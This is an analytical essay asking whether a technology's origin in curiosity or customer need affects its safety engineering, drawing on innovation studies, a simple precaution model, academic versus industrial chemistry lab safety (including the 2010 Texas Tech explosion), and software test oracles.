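# Curiosity-driven and need-driven development: does a technology's origin change how much safety engineering it gets?

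## Technology push, demand pull and safety engineering

Some technologies begin with researchers who want to find out what is possible, and others with a customer who needs something done. This difference might affect safety, because a team with a customer has to write down what its product must do and can then test the product against that, while a team following its curiosity has nothing comparable to test against. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, grew largely out of research. Application builders, the companies that make products for particular users, often on a model that someone else trained, mostly start from a customer. If the argument is right, the laboratories should do less safety engineering than the builders. Whether they do depends partly on whether a technology's origin changes how much safety engineering it gets at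 all.

Economists use "technology push" for innovation in which people start from a new technical possibility and then look for uses, and "demand pull" for innovation that starts from a recognised need or market. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, point out that the pure versions of both views assume a linear process between science and users, and differ only on which end starts it.

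Technology push is easily confused with curiosity, which is a motive, and with a capability-first culture. Curiosity-driven development mainly aims to find out what is true or possible, with no user's requirement to meet. Its opposite, need-driven development, aims to meet a stated need of an identifiable customer. An organisation has a capability-first culture if it rewards new performance ahead of defined and verified behaviour, whatever its motive.

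Technology push, curiosity-driven research and a capability-first culture do not always occur together. Chidamber and Kon retell a 1976 history by Casey of high-fructose corn syrup, a cheap sweetener that transformed its industry. For the sweetener business this was technology push, since the innovation did not come out of research aimed at a product. Yet the research behind it consisted of medically oriented studies of cell metabolism, so the scientists did have a need in mind, but a medical one. A capability-first culture can also grow up around a very demanding customer. If an air force puts range and speed above everything else, its contractors will too. We would therefore learn little about curiosity-driven development from evidence that such a culture neglects safety.

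### Where innovations come from

After the Second World War, Americans usually saw technology as applied science. Thirtle and Ruttan (1986), in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion*, trace this view's influence to the science administrator Vannevar Bush's report on post-war research, which became the charter for American science policy. On this view, technology push comes before demand pull almost by definition.

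The economist Jacob Schmookler argued the opposite. According to Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, Schmookler held that the ability to invent is widespread and responds to profit, and that a larger market attracts more invention, partly because inventions for it pay better and partly because more people run into its problems. He tested this by counting American patents on capital goods (machinery and equipment) according to the industry that would use them. Across as many as 23 industries, in various periods between 1936 and 1950, differences in investment statistically accounted for 85% to 92% of the differences in patenting. When he sorted a different sample of patents by the industry that produced the inventions, sales accounted for only about 43%. Although he was the leading theorist of demand, Schmookler also gave supply a substantial role, attributing the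 gap to the richer stock of knowledge that firms in fields such as chemicals and electronics could draw on, which he called technological opportunity.

Scherer repeated Schmookler's analysis with patents from 443 large corporations and all 245 manufacturing industries in the official classification. Investment accounted for about 54% of the variation in capital goods patents. Purchases or value added, used as measures of demand, accounted for only 15% to 20% of the variation in industrial materials patents. Demand pull was real but considerably weaker than Schmookler's smaller sample had suggested.

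Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed the studies most often cited for demand pull and argued that they confused human wants with market demand. Wants are unlimited, and any product that sells satisfies some want, so a researcher who counts wants will find demand behind every success. Mowery and Rosenberg did not deny that demand matters, but they proposed a stricter test, a demonstrable shift in the demand curve that a firm faces, meaning that buyers would take more at the same price. A 1969 study by Myers and Marquis shows how broadly demand could be defined. It found that market factors were primary in 45% of successful innovations, manufacturing factors in 30% and technical opportunity in 21%, then combined the first two figures and classed three quarters of the innovations as responses to demand.

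Two large American studies from the same period reached opposite conclusions. The Defense Department ran one of them, Project Hindsight, to learn what its research money had bought. Teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems, including the Minuteman missile, a torpedo, a howitzer and a night-vision scope, for science or technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had lacked. They traced each novelty back to "events", defined as a new idea together with the work that examined or tested it, and documented 710. Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 summary in *Science*, reported that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the events. Undirected science accounted for 0.3%, or about two events.

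The National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected science, commissioned a reply. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials for computer memory), the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for trapping unstable molecules). Its researchers classed about 70% of the events they traced as "non-mission" research, which they defined as a search for knowledge without special regard for application.

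The obvious explanation for the difference is how far back each study looked. Hindsight counted only contributions made after the war, so it looked back about 20 years at most. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s, and its history of ferrites runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to computers in the early 1950s. Non-mission research in the TRACES histories peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, so a 20-year window would miss most of it.

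A rough calculation from the TRACES data suggests that the window explains only part of the disagreement. Twenty years before the innovation, about 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, against 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Cutting everything earlier would leave 30% of the first group and 62% of the second. If we treat all events outside the non-mission group as mission-oriented, the non-mission share falls from 70% to a little over half. That is a large drop, but the share is still far above 0.3%.

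The choice of technologies and the rules of counting must account for much of the rest. The Hindsight teams studied improved versions of existing equipment, where one would expect most of the new ideas to be engineering ideas. The TRACES researchers studied wholly new civilian products and stopped counting once each product appeared, which leaves out the engineering that usually follows. The Hindsight definition of an event also favoured ideas that were promptly used. And a count gives every event equal weight, whether it is the transistor or a better seal. *Project Hindsight* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, acknowledges much of this. It warns readers against drawing conclusions about the value of the total stock of knowledge, and doubts that people ignorant of wave mechanics could have invented the transistor.

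Some findings in that final report fit neither side. Only 61% of the events aimed to meet a specific system requirement, which suggests that roughly a third addressed a defence need without any particular weapon in view. The report singles out four areas of scientific work as especially important: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of this research was independent of any weapon programme, but the people guiding it knew in detail what problems design engineers faced.

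The political scientist Donald Stokes later gave such work its own category. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), he replaced the single scale from basic to applied research with two separate questions: does the researcher seek fundamental understanding, and does the researcher have a use in mind? Niels Bohr's work on the atom sought only understanding, while Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting aimed only at use. Louis Pasteur's studies of microbes had both aims, founding a science while solving problems for brewers and doctors. A project can therefore be driven strongly by both curiosity and need.

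Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg had criticized the linear model on different grounds in a chapter of *The Positive Sum Strategy* (1986). In their "chain-linked" model, innovation usually starts with a design. Engineers draw on existing knowledge first and turn to research when that knowledge runs out, which can happen at any stage. Problems found in testing or in use send them back to earlier stages. An innovation with this history has no single starting point. Langrish and colleagues had found the same difficulty in 1972, when they disagreed about where an innovation had originated despite working from the same facts.

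Thirtle and Ruttan concluded that the debate over whether technology push or demand pull has priority was misplaced, because new knowledge opens possibilities and demand draws resources towards research, and the two are compatible. That seems right. For the question of safety, it means that "curiosity-driven" and "need-driven" describe the main aim of a piece of work at a particular time, and the label can change as the work goes on.

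A larger gap is that Hindsight and TRACES measured where innovations came from but not how safely engineers built them. A finding that 95% of the ideas in a missile answered a military need does not show whether the engineers analysed what would happen if the missile caught fire in its launch tube.

### What safety engineering consists of

Safety engineering means identifying hazards, setting safety requirements, designing to meet them and checking that the design does so. A portable electric heater is a simple example of these steps, and the figures given for it are illustrative.

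The engineers start with hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the heater could cause harm. It could give someone a shock through a damaged cable, burn a child who touches the grille, or fall over and set fire to a carpet. Some analysts start from a component and work out what follows if it fails, while others start from the harm and work backwards to the combinations of events that would produce it. A carpet fire, for example, requires the heater to fall over and the power to stay on. If one heater in 100 falls over each year and the cut-off switch fails one time in 1,000, then one heater in 100,000 starts a fire each year, and a company with a million heaters in people's homes should expect ten fires annually. The analysis shows the company that somebody has to decide whether ten is acceptable.

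The next step is to write a specification, a set of statements about what a system must and must not do, and under what conditions, precise enough to test against. "The heater should be safe if knocked over" is too vague, because two honest testers could disagree about whether a given heater meets it. A much better requirement is "The heater must cut its own power within two seconds of tilting more than 45 degrees in any direction."

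The engineers then design a remedy. The best one removes the hazard, for example with a heating element too cool to ignite carpet. If that element is too weak to warm a room, they can add a protective device, such as a spring-loaded button under the base that pops out and cuts the power when the heater leaves the floor. A warning label is the last resort, since it protects only the people who read and follow it.

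Verification checks that the design meets the requirement. Testers tip the heater over on concrete repeatedly and the switch works every time. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 falls, they need about 3,000 falls without a failure, because a switch that failed once in 1,000 falls would have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05). Ruling out rare failures takes many tests, which is one reason engineers also rely on analysis and on parts with a long record.

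Suppose the heater passes, and the company then lends a few to families with deep carpets. The button sinks into the pile, the heater keeps cutting out, and some families tape the button down. The heater still meets its full specification, but it is dangerous, and the engineers have to add a hazard to their list.

The last step is to ensure that whoever learns about the tape has the authority to hold the shipment, or quick access to someone who does, even if the shops have already advertised the heater. Without that authority, the earlier steps produce paperwork but do not stop the heaters from shipping. In some industries a regulator holds part of the authority and will not let a system operate until the developer presents a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

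### Why a need might help, and why it might hurt

The argument for expecting more safety engineering in need-driven work is that a need supplies a purpose, such as keeping a bedroom warm overnight. From that purpose, engineers can specify what the device must do and what it must never do. They can then test whether it passes or fails, and a customer can refuse a product that fails. Curiosity-driven work has no such need to start from. A researcher who wants to know whether a new ceramic will glow at 900 degrees has no user's requirement to meet, so no result counts as a failure and no customer is waiting to reject it. Some critics of general-purpose AI go further and argue that nobody can specify a system meant for every purpose.

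Each of these links can break. Turning a purpose into a specification requires somebody who understands the technology well enough to say what it should do, and the Hindsight records show that a customer's need does not guarantee this. In at least three programmes, the Bullpup missile, the C-141 cargo aircraft and the Lance missile, the Defense Department began development after receiving assurances that the necessary knowledge was in hand. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded from the dates of the events that the assurances were wrong. About 41% of the traced events for Lance came after development had started, and for Minuteman II, another missile, the figure was 60%. The department was rich and technically expert and knew what it wanted the weapons for, but its contractors were still inventing large parts of them during development.

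A specification that comes from a need may also leave safety out, because customers mostly specify performance. Mowery and Rosenberg's distinction between wants and demand applies well to safety. Everybody wants a heater that will not start a fire, but that want becomes demand only when buyers pay more for the safer heater or refuse to buy the other one. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart will do neither. The family in the flat upstairs would suffer from the same fire, but their want does not add to demand because they are not buying the heater.

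Customers can refuse a product only if they have an alternative. A customer with one supplier and an urgent need may accept a product that fails its tests and hope to fix it later.

On the rival argument, a need can even reduce safety engineering, because it also brings a price and a deadline. A shop that orders heaters for November has no use for them in March. If the test on deep carpets reveals a problem in October, the manufacturer will miss the season by fixing it. A researcher with no delivery date can usually wait, can abandon the project without breaking a contract, and in the early stages exposes only a few people to any failure.

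Fixed prices add to this pressure. Project Hindsight described the late inventions it had found as incompatible with the Pentagon's preference for fixed-price development contracts. It was discussing procurement and drew no conclusion about safety, but a contractor who has promised a price and then discovers that the design needs more research may take the money from testing.

A deadline can also help safety indirectly. Polaris A-1, the first American ballistic missile launched from submarines, had a very tight schedule, and the Hindsight teams found surprisingly little new technology in it. Its designers adapted torpedo-launching methods from before 1945 and shock absorption from the gear that stops aircraft on carriers. Engineers in a hurry may prefer parts whose failures they already know about. So a deadline's effect on safety probably depends on whether proven parts can do the job.

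Push and pull may not be the only influences on safety, either. The organisational researcher Amy Fraher adds a third, "safety pull", in which organisations help innovators and front-line operators question a technology's safety.

### A model of precaution

Both arguments are about incentives and information, and economists who study accident law have a standard model for those. A developer chooses how much to spend on safety, s, in millions of dollars. Spending lowers the probability of an accident, p(s). An accident does harm H, of which the developer bears a share λ through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or damage to its own property and staff. The developer picks s to minimise

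s + λ·p(s)·H

which is the cost of precaution plus the harm the developer expects to pay for. Assume that each extra million removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk:

p(s) = p0·e^(−ks)

Here p0 is the probability of an accident with no safety spending and k measures how well the spending works. The developer should keep spending as long as another dollar saves more than a dollar of its own expected loss. At the best level the two are equal, so λ·k·p(s)·H = 1, and solving for s gives

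s = (1/k)·ln(λ·k·p0·H)

provided that λ·k·p0·H is greater than 1. Otherwise even the first dollar costs more than it saves the developer, and the best s is zero.

The values p0 = 0.2, k = 0.5 and H = $100 million are illustrative and describe no real technology. With them, each million dollars spent cuts the remaining risk by about 39%, and k·p0·H equals 10.

| Share of harm the developer bears (λ) | Best safety spending ($ million) | Probability of an accident | Spending plus all expected harm ($ million) |
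|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 2% | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 4% | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 10% | 11.4 |
| 0.1 or less | 0 | 20% | 20 |

The last column includes harm to everyone, including people who have no say. Compared with a developer who bears all of the harm, one who bears a tenth of it spends $4.6 million less on safety and leaves society $13.4 million worse off. This can happen without malice or stupidity. A company with only $20 million in assets cannot pay more than $20 million in damages, so in a $100 million accident its λ is about 0.2, however strict the law is.

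The formula has no term for why the developer started. Two developers with the same λ and the same beliefs about p will spend the same amount, even if one was pursuing a theory and the other was filling an order. Technologies differ in p0, k and H, so a missile deserves more precaution than a heater, no matter who first wanted it. In this form of the model, origin matters only if it changes λ or what the developer knows about p.

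A large customer could raise or lower λ. It may insist on a contract that makes the supplier pay for accidents, which raises λ. Or it may want the product badly enough to promise to bear the losses itself, which lowers λ. In both cases, harm to bystanders stays outside the contract unless the law brings it in.

The argument against curiosity-driven work is more promising if it rests on developers' knowledge of p. If a developer bears all the harm but believes that p0 is 0.02 when it is really 0.2, the developer will calculate that λ·k·p0·H is exactly 1 and that the best safety spending is zero. Underestimating the danger tenfold reduces safety spending as much as escaping nine tenths of the liability. People who build something for the first time have no accident statistics to correct them, whereas a heater manufacturer has decades of fire records. But this problem comes more from novelty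 than from motive. Customers sometimes need things that nobody has built before, as the missile programmes show. Researchers studying how a thing behaves may also learn its dangers sooner than a team that stops looking once the product meets its specification.

The rival argument should also account for deadlines. Suppose that every $1 million spent on testing also delays the launch enough to lose $1 million in sales. Precaution then costs twice as much, and a developer who bears all the harm cuts safety spending from $4.6 million to $3.2 million, which raises the probability of an accident from 2% to 4%. Halving λ has the same effect. A customer's need could therefore reduce safety work through a deadline, separately from λ, even when the developer would pay for every injury.

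The model leaves out a lot. Regulators sometimes fix the level of precaution directly, and many engineers refuse to ship something dangerous regardless of the calculation. The model is still useful because it shifts attention from a developer's motives to facts that an outsider can check.

### Comparing one technology with another

Four questions cover most of those facts, and they can be put to a university laboratory as easily as to an aircraft manufacturer:

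- What did the developers specify beforehand, and did the specification cover harm as well as performance?
- What did they test, and under conditions how close to real use?
- Who could stop the work, and did that person lose anything by stopping it?
- Who bore the harm when something went wrong?

The answers describe safety effort, not accident records. In the table, the developer who spends $4.6 million has a 2% chance of an accident, and the developer who spends nothing has a 20% chance. If each runs one project, the probability that neither has an accident is 0.98 × 0.80, or about 78%. So more than three-quarters of the time, the careful developer and the careless one would have identical records. Records become informative only after many projects or many years of use, which a new technology doesn't have.

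Accidents also distort the evidence. An inquiry after a disaster reveals who knew what and who could have stopped the work, but outsiders rarely get such a view of a project that went well. Well-documented failures are therefore easier to find than well-documented successes, among both curiosity-driven and need-driven projects. A few cases picked for their contrasts can refute a general rule about origin and safety, or reveal the mechanism behind a difference, but they cannot show how often curiosity-driven projects neglect safety or whether need-driven ones neglect it less.

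## Chemistry in university and company laboratories

Chemistry offers a nearly matched comparison between curiosity-driven and need-driven work. University and company chemists handle many of the same solvents, acids and compressed gases, often in the same kinds of glassware. Many chemists work in both settings, since most chemistry graduate students later take jobs in industry. A university group's main aim is usually to find something out, while a company laboratory's is to develop a product. If a customer's need leads to more safety engineering, company laboratories should have more of it than university ones.

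The split between university and company laboratories is far from a perfect match for the split between curiosity-driven and need-driven work. Prpich and Unnerstall (2022), in *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*, point out that university experiments rarely grow beyond benchtop scale, run intermittently, and depend on researchers who often work alone and leave when their degree or project ends. The aims also overlap, since companies do some exploratory research and many university groups have a sponsor with a use in mind. Even a clear difference in safety between the two kinds of laboratory could therefore come from something other than the aim of the research.

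### The explosion at Texas Tech

On 7 January 2010, a fifth-year graduate student at Texas Tech University was stirring a powder in a mortar when it detonated. He lost three fingers, and the blast burned his hands and face and injured one eye. *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the Chemical Safety Board's report, is based mainly on interviews because the laboratory's notebooks had no dates and did not always list amounts. The Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but has no power to regulate.

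The powder was a derivative of nickel hydrazine perchlorate, an explosive. The Department of Homeland Security was paying for research on detecting explosives that might become a threat, and Texas Tech's share included making new ones and measuring their properties. The two professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams on the amount anyone could make. They told some students and assumed that senior students would tell the rest. None of the students the Board interviewed knew of a strict limit. They believed they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

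About a month before the explosion, the student and a first-year student he was mentoring began making the compound in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. These batches were too small for a full set of measurements. One test, in which a weight falls on a sample to show how easily a blow sets it off, used 15 to 20 milligrams per drop and needed several drops from different heights. The students also had a reasonable scientific concern that separate batches might differ, making the measurements harder to compare. So they decided to make about 10 grams at once, roughly 100 times the limit. Nobody weighed the product, so the true amount is unknown. They did not consult the professors, and no written rule required them to.

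The students had noticed that small amounts of the product did not ignite or explode on impact when wet with water or hexane, a solvent, and they assumed the same was true of large amounts. The senior student saw clumps in the product, moved about half of it into a mortar, added hexane and gently broke the clumps up. He wore goggles while he did this, then took them off and walked away. He did not put them back on when he returned to stir the powder once more.

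The same research groups had two near misses about three years earlier. In one, a student's reaction began giving off nitrogen with loud bangs. Another student suggested taking it out of its ice bath, the banging got worse, and the student running the reaction fled. The lesson people remembered was that a student should stay to brief the emergency services. In the other, a student confused two units of measurement and made 30 grams of a known explosive. A professor found out at a group meeting and immediately divided the explosive into smaller portions. The student who was later injured saw this, but nobody reported it outside the research groups.

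The Board found gaps at every level above the laboratory bench:

| Level | What existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | A spoken limit on quantity and weekly meetings about results | Written procedures, and a rule on when to consult the professors |
| Chemistry department | Inspections, and a 1991 safety video for teaching assistants | Compulsory training, and consistent repair of the faults that inspectors found |
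| University safety office | Inspections of laboratories | Authority to close a laboratory |
| University chemical safety plan | Written procedures and advance approval for work with substances such as carcinogens | The same for explosives |
| Federal laboratory standard | Rules on exposure to toxic chemicals | A requirement to evaluate explosion hazards, and legal force at a Texas state university |
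| Department of Homeland Security | Standard terms on human and animal subjects | Any specific terms on the safety of people handling explosives |

Texas Tech's safety office reported to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no authority over professors. Some professors thought that inspectors who told the department chair about violations were building a case against them, while the inspectors saw themselves as consultants. The people who looked for hazards therefore had no dependable way to reach the people who could stop the work.

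The case also suggests that a practical need does not necessarily bring a safety specification with it. The Department of Homeland Security funded the research for a practical purpose and could withdraw the money. Yet the contract with Texas Tech was meant to give researchers as much scientific freedom as the programme's objectives allowed, and the department's own agreement left the universities responsible for researchers' safety. Its officials had specified what they wanted to learn, much as other customers specify performance.

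The limit of 100 milligrams suggests that curiosity-driven work can have a specification, because researchers can specify the conditions of an experiment without knowing its result. Nobody could predict how a new explosive would behave, since that was what the group wanted to find out, but anyone with a laboratory balance could have checked whether a batch weighed more than 100 milligrams.

After the explosion, the universities in the programme stopped their work on explosives, for about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months elsewhere. An outside board of experts recommended a limit of 500 milligrams, following a Navy guideline that this amount can injure someone but not permanently. The Texas Tech professors chose a limit of 50 milligrams and had a university committee record it. From 2011 the Department of Homeland Security required universities in its research centres to identify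 hazards and have independent experts review their safety procedures. The programme's scientific aim stayed the same, so that aim had not prevented these precautions earlier.

### The claim that university laboratories are 11 times as dangerous

For years, the usual evidence that university laboratories are less safe than company ones was the claim that researchers are 11 times more likely to get hurt in an academic laboratory than in an industrial one. William Banholzer of Dow and executives at two other chemical companies made this claim in a letter to *Chemical & Engineering News*, the American Chemical Society's magazine, which printed it in May 2013. They attributed the figure to federal statistics and called the facts "unequivocal" (Chemjobber, 2016, *There are no available national statistics about injury and illness rates*).

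Jyllian Kemsley, an editor at the magazine who had not seen the letter before it was printed, asked the authors where the number came from. They had compared the injury and illness rate for whole academic institutions, including groundskeepers and dining hall staff, with Dow's overall rate (Kemsley, 2016, *Source of the OSHA statement*). The magazine added a correction to the letter in August 2016, more than three years after printing it.

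Banholzer's comparison was also flawed because it set the entire college and university sector against Dow alone instead of the chemical manufacturing sector. In *Source of the OSHA statement*, Backus (2016), who ran environmental health and safety at Washington University in St. Louis, describes a conversation with Banholzer and notes that by the same method one could also have called laboratories at DuPont and Corning three to five times as dangerous as an "industrial lab".

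It is hard to tell whether the errors make laboratories look safer or more dangerous than they are. At Washington University, the laboratories had a much lower injury rate than the university as a whole, so a university-wide rate probably overstates the risk in laboratories. Banholzer replied that most universities leave student injuries out of their figures. If a university also leaves students out of the headcount, its rate will be too low only if students get hurt more often than employees do. That is plausible, because students have less experience, but nobody has the numbers. Princeton's safety director said in the same discussion that several universities had found their rates close to or below those of Dow or DuPont. Those comparisons would also leave out any student whom a university does not count as an employee.

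Similar claims are much older than the letter. Education Week (1989) reported an estimate that injuries were 10 to 50 times as frequent in school and college laboratories as in the chemical industry. The estimate probably came from James Kaufman, who ran a laboratory safety institute and told Backus that he had based his estimates on 1980s surveys of a few chemistry departments.

Banholzer may still be right that university laboratories are less safe than industrial ones, as he continued to maintain in Undark's *Warning* (2016). Backus and Kemsley both rejected his number but agreed with him that academic safety needed to improve. However, their agreement rests on experience and accident reports, which can't be used to calculate a ratio between the risks in the two settings.

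### Better evidence

John Trant, a chemist at the University of Windsor in Canada, joined his department's safety committee and looked for training methods that had reduced accidents. He found very little, according to University Affairs' *Paper raises concerns about the lack of research on academic lab safety*. He and Dana Ménard, a clinical psychologist, then surveyed the whole field of academic lab safety.

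*A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) found no comprehensive data on how often accidents happen in academic laboratories. The Chemical Safety Board had listed 120 accidents since 2001, but only those serious enough that universities had to report them. The only proper epidemiological study across several institutions covered 574 accidents in Colorado between 1966 and 1984. Of these, 81% happened in teaching laboratories, and many involved techniques that chemists have since abandoned, such as sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth. Voluntary reports can't make up for the missing data, because in several surveys 25% to 38% of laboratory workers had been involved in an accident or injury that their supervisor never heard about.

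Studies of safety training had other weaknesses. Researchers rarely used a control group, often introduced several measures at once, and usually evaluated programmes they had set up themselves. Few counted accidents before and after the training.

The most useful comparison in the review comes from a 2016 study by Schröder and colleagues, who asked researchers in three kinds of workplace about their habits.

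| What researchers reported | University | Government | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risks | 18% | 36% | 43% |
| Consistently wearing a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Consistently wearing eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |

These figures are self-reported, and people overstate their good habits. Company researchers may do this more than university researchers, since admitting to a violation could get them fired. But company researchers were more than twice as likely to report assessing risks, and it would take a lot of exaggeration to produce that gap. Even so, more than half of them did not report assessing risks. The figures are more relevant here than injury counts because they measure safety effort directly.

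Answers from government researchers help to separate the effect of curiosity from that of organisation. Government laboratories do a good deal of basic research, but according to the National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014) they resemble companies in having central funding and a strong chain of command. Their researchers answered more like company researchers on risk assessment and eye protection, but more like university researchers on lab coats. This is only weak evidence that management matters more than the research aim, because the answers were compared by employer and not by aim.

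In 2022 Prpich and Unnerstall still relied on the same comparison between 18% and 43%. They also wrote that academic laboratories have fewer serious accidents and deaths than industry because the experiments are smaller and involve fewer people. This contradicts Banholzer's ranking, and like Banholzer they gave no rates to support it. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of injury rates in university and company research laboratories. The available evidence suggests that company chemists take more precautions, but it does not establish who gets hurt more often.

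### Curiosity or the way universities work?

The National Research Council, the arm of the US National Academies that advises the government, attributed weak safety in academic laboratories mainly to how universities operate. It compared a professor to the owner of a small business and the university president to a mayor. The professor raises most of the group's money from outside, chooses the research and answers to no boss about safety. The head of department could in principle intervene, but usually serves for only three to five years before returning to being a colleague, and so has good reason to avoid conflict.

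Trainees do most of the bench work in university laboratories, and they take what they have learned with them when they leave. Many depend on their professor for their pay as well as their degree, which discourages them from reporting a hazard or a near miss. They are also in a hurry. One student told the National Research Council that "time is thesis". Professors need papers and grants for promotion, and few universities appear to give them credit for safety work. In industrial laboratories, managers can fire people for safety violations.

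The law adds to the difference. Federal workplace safety rules do not cover students who are not employees. They also do not cover state employees, although many states have their own plans that do. In April 2011 an undergraduate, Michele Dufault, died in a lathe accident at Yale. The federal regulator concluded that the lathe did not meet safety standards, which Yale disputed. *Safe and scientifically sound* (Arnold, 2011) reports that the regulator could not fine Yale because Dufault was not an employee. Chemjobber contrasts such cases with the death of Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose clothes caught fire in December 2008 when she spilled a chemical that ignites in air. Sangji was an employee, so California's regulator had jurisdiction. In the precaution model, gaps in the law lower λ, the share of the harm that a university has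 to pay for.

Most of these explanations have little to do with curiosity. If a university group switched from studying explosives to developing a detector for an airport, its students would still leave after a few years, its professor would still have no boss on safety matters, and the law would still not treat all its students as employees. Pressure to publish comes from rewarding speed rather than from curiosity, since a chemist who only wanted to know the answer would not mind much if a rival published it first. Companies face similar pressure from launch dates.

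Universities give professors academic freedom partly so that they can follow their own questions, and some professors see inspections as an intrusion on it. In a survey by Schröder and colleagues, 23% of researchers thought that safety regulations impeded scientific discovery. To that extent, curiosity has shaped how universities are organised. But universities already separate the freedom to choose a question from the freedom to choose any method. The contracts behind the Texas Tech research required committees to approve work on human subjects, animals and recombinant DNA before it began. They could have required the same for explosives, and after the accident the university extended its committee's reviews to cover them.

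Novelty is the strongest link between curiosity and weak safety work. Researchers keep changing what they do, while much of hazard analysis was developed around processes that run the same way every day. The Chemical Safety Board reproduced an industry handbook's chart of seven hazard analysis methods, which recommends five for routine operation but only three for research and development. One of those three, however, is simply to ask "what if" questions. At Texas Tech, a good question would have been "What if we make a hundred times as much?", which can be asked without accident statistics.

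Scientific journals make new research more dangerous than it has to be by publishing too little safety information. Ménard and Trant cite a study by Grabowski and Goode of how chemists write about 11 compounds with known hazards. The compounds came up 107 times, and only one article gave any cautionary information. Since 2017 the American Chemical Society has asked authors in its journals to describe hazards, but only "as appropriate".

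Company research laboratories also do new chemistry, and they seem to manage it with fairly simple rules. An anonymous industrial chemist commented on Chemjobber's blog that anyone planning a new reaction, or a larger version of an old one, had to fill out forms and get two people to sign them. Texas Tech had no such rule. Dow (2019) quotes a recruit who had never seen people write procedures before an experiment until joining the company. These are anecdotes, and Dow picked its quotation to promote its safety programme, but they fit the survey figures. The anonymous chemist also disputed the letter's claim that companies spend weeks retraining graduates, and remembered about a day of laboratory safety training.

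### Dow and the University of Minnesota

If organisation explains most of the difference, a university should be able to adopt company practices without changing what it studies. The University of Minnesota tried this in 2012 with help from Dow (University of Minnesota, 2011; the press release's printed date is evidently a year too early). Its chemists and chemical engineers kept their research programmes, and Dow contributed advice and examples of its own methods.

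Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers ran the programme, with a safety officer from each of 59 research groups. The National Research Council reports that they surveyed their colleagues, toured one another's laboratories and visited Dow's site in Michigan. They then organised inspections and a clean-up week, and opened seminars and group meetings with "safety moments", short presentations about a hazard. The Minnesota Daily reported that some professors thought the effort unnecessary or too time-consuming, although one of the students involved said support was growing.

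*Quantitative and Qualitative Indicators of Safety Culture Evolution* (Adrahtas, Ramirez Lopez and colleagues, 2022) reports ten years of inspection scores, which give some idea of what happened next. Each semester, two to four safety officers from other groups visit a laboratory and score it on items such as eyewash stations, clutter and waste labels. More than 45 laboratories take part, and the share of items that "need attention" has fallen since 2012.

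The safety officers changed the scoring system several times, first using yes-or-no answers and later adding more grades, which makes the trend harder to interpret. The criteria also became stricter, which should have produced more bad scores, so the improvement probably does not come from growing leniency. A better reason for caution is that bad scores dropped sharply in the autumn of 2020, when the groups inspected themselves during the pandemic, and rose again on many items when visiting teams returned the following year. If people mark their own laboratories generously, they may also be somewhat generous to colleagues who will soon inspect theirs.

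Adrahtas and colleagues report no injury rates and do not compare the two departments with any others, so it is unclear whether the programme prevented accidents. It does show that a large number of university laboratories can add regular inspections and a named safety officer in every research group, and maintain both for a decade, while continuing the same kind of research. *The Joint Safety Team at the University of Minnesota, Twin Cities* (Espinasse, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2021) reports that other universities have begun to copy the model.

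Dow's role as an outside adviser on safety looks more like Fraher's safety pull, although one could argue that it brought a customer's need into the university. The company recruits heavily at Minnesota and wanted graduates who already had safe habits. The departments also had reason to keep it happy, because it had promised $25 million a year for ten years to 11 institutions, including Minnesota. But Dow was a customer for the graduates and did not specify what the chemists should discover or make.

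Chemical engineers at the University of Virginia had a similar programme much earlier. More than 30 years ago, after a potentially serious incident involving a student working alone with toxic chemicals, the department's industrial advisers pressed it to act. The department wrote a safety manual, set up a committee led by professors and began annual seminars. Prpich and Unnerstall, who work there, say that the programme lost momentum as the professors who had supported it retired or left and new ones arrived with other priorities. They began to revive it in 2019, starting with safety moments. The department was doing academic research throughout these changes.

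## Software testing by scientists and by product teams

Researchers can observe specification and testing more directly in software than in chemistry. A scientist who writes a program to analyse an experiment and a company team that writes one for customers may use the same language and tools, and both can report whether and how they test their code. If a customer's need leads to more testing, the company team should test more than the scientist.

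A unit test checks one small part of a program on its own, such as the function that calculates overtime. A system test runs the whole program from input to output. Both need a correct answer for comparison. A regression test instead reruns old inputs after somebody has changed the code and compares the new output with the earlier output, so it can show that the change altered the result but not that the result was ever right.

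### The missing oracle

Software engineers call a source of correct answers a "test oracle". A payroll program has a good one, because anyone can work out the correct pay by hand. If an employee earns $20 an hour, and time and a half beyond 40 hours, the program should print $950 for a 45-hour week (40 × 20 + 5 × 30).

Suppose an astronomer writes a simulation of three stars orbiting one another to find out whether one will eventually escape. In the simulation, the smallest star escapes after two million years. Nobody can look up the correct answer, because the astronomer wrote the program to find it.

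The astronomer can still run some partial checks. The total energy of the three stars should stay constant, so if it drifts, something is wrong. The astronomer can also set the third star's mass to zero, a case with a known answer, because the other two should then orbit each other exactly as Newton's laws predict.

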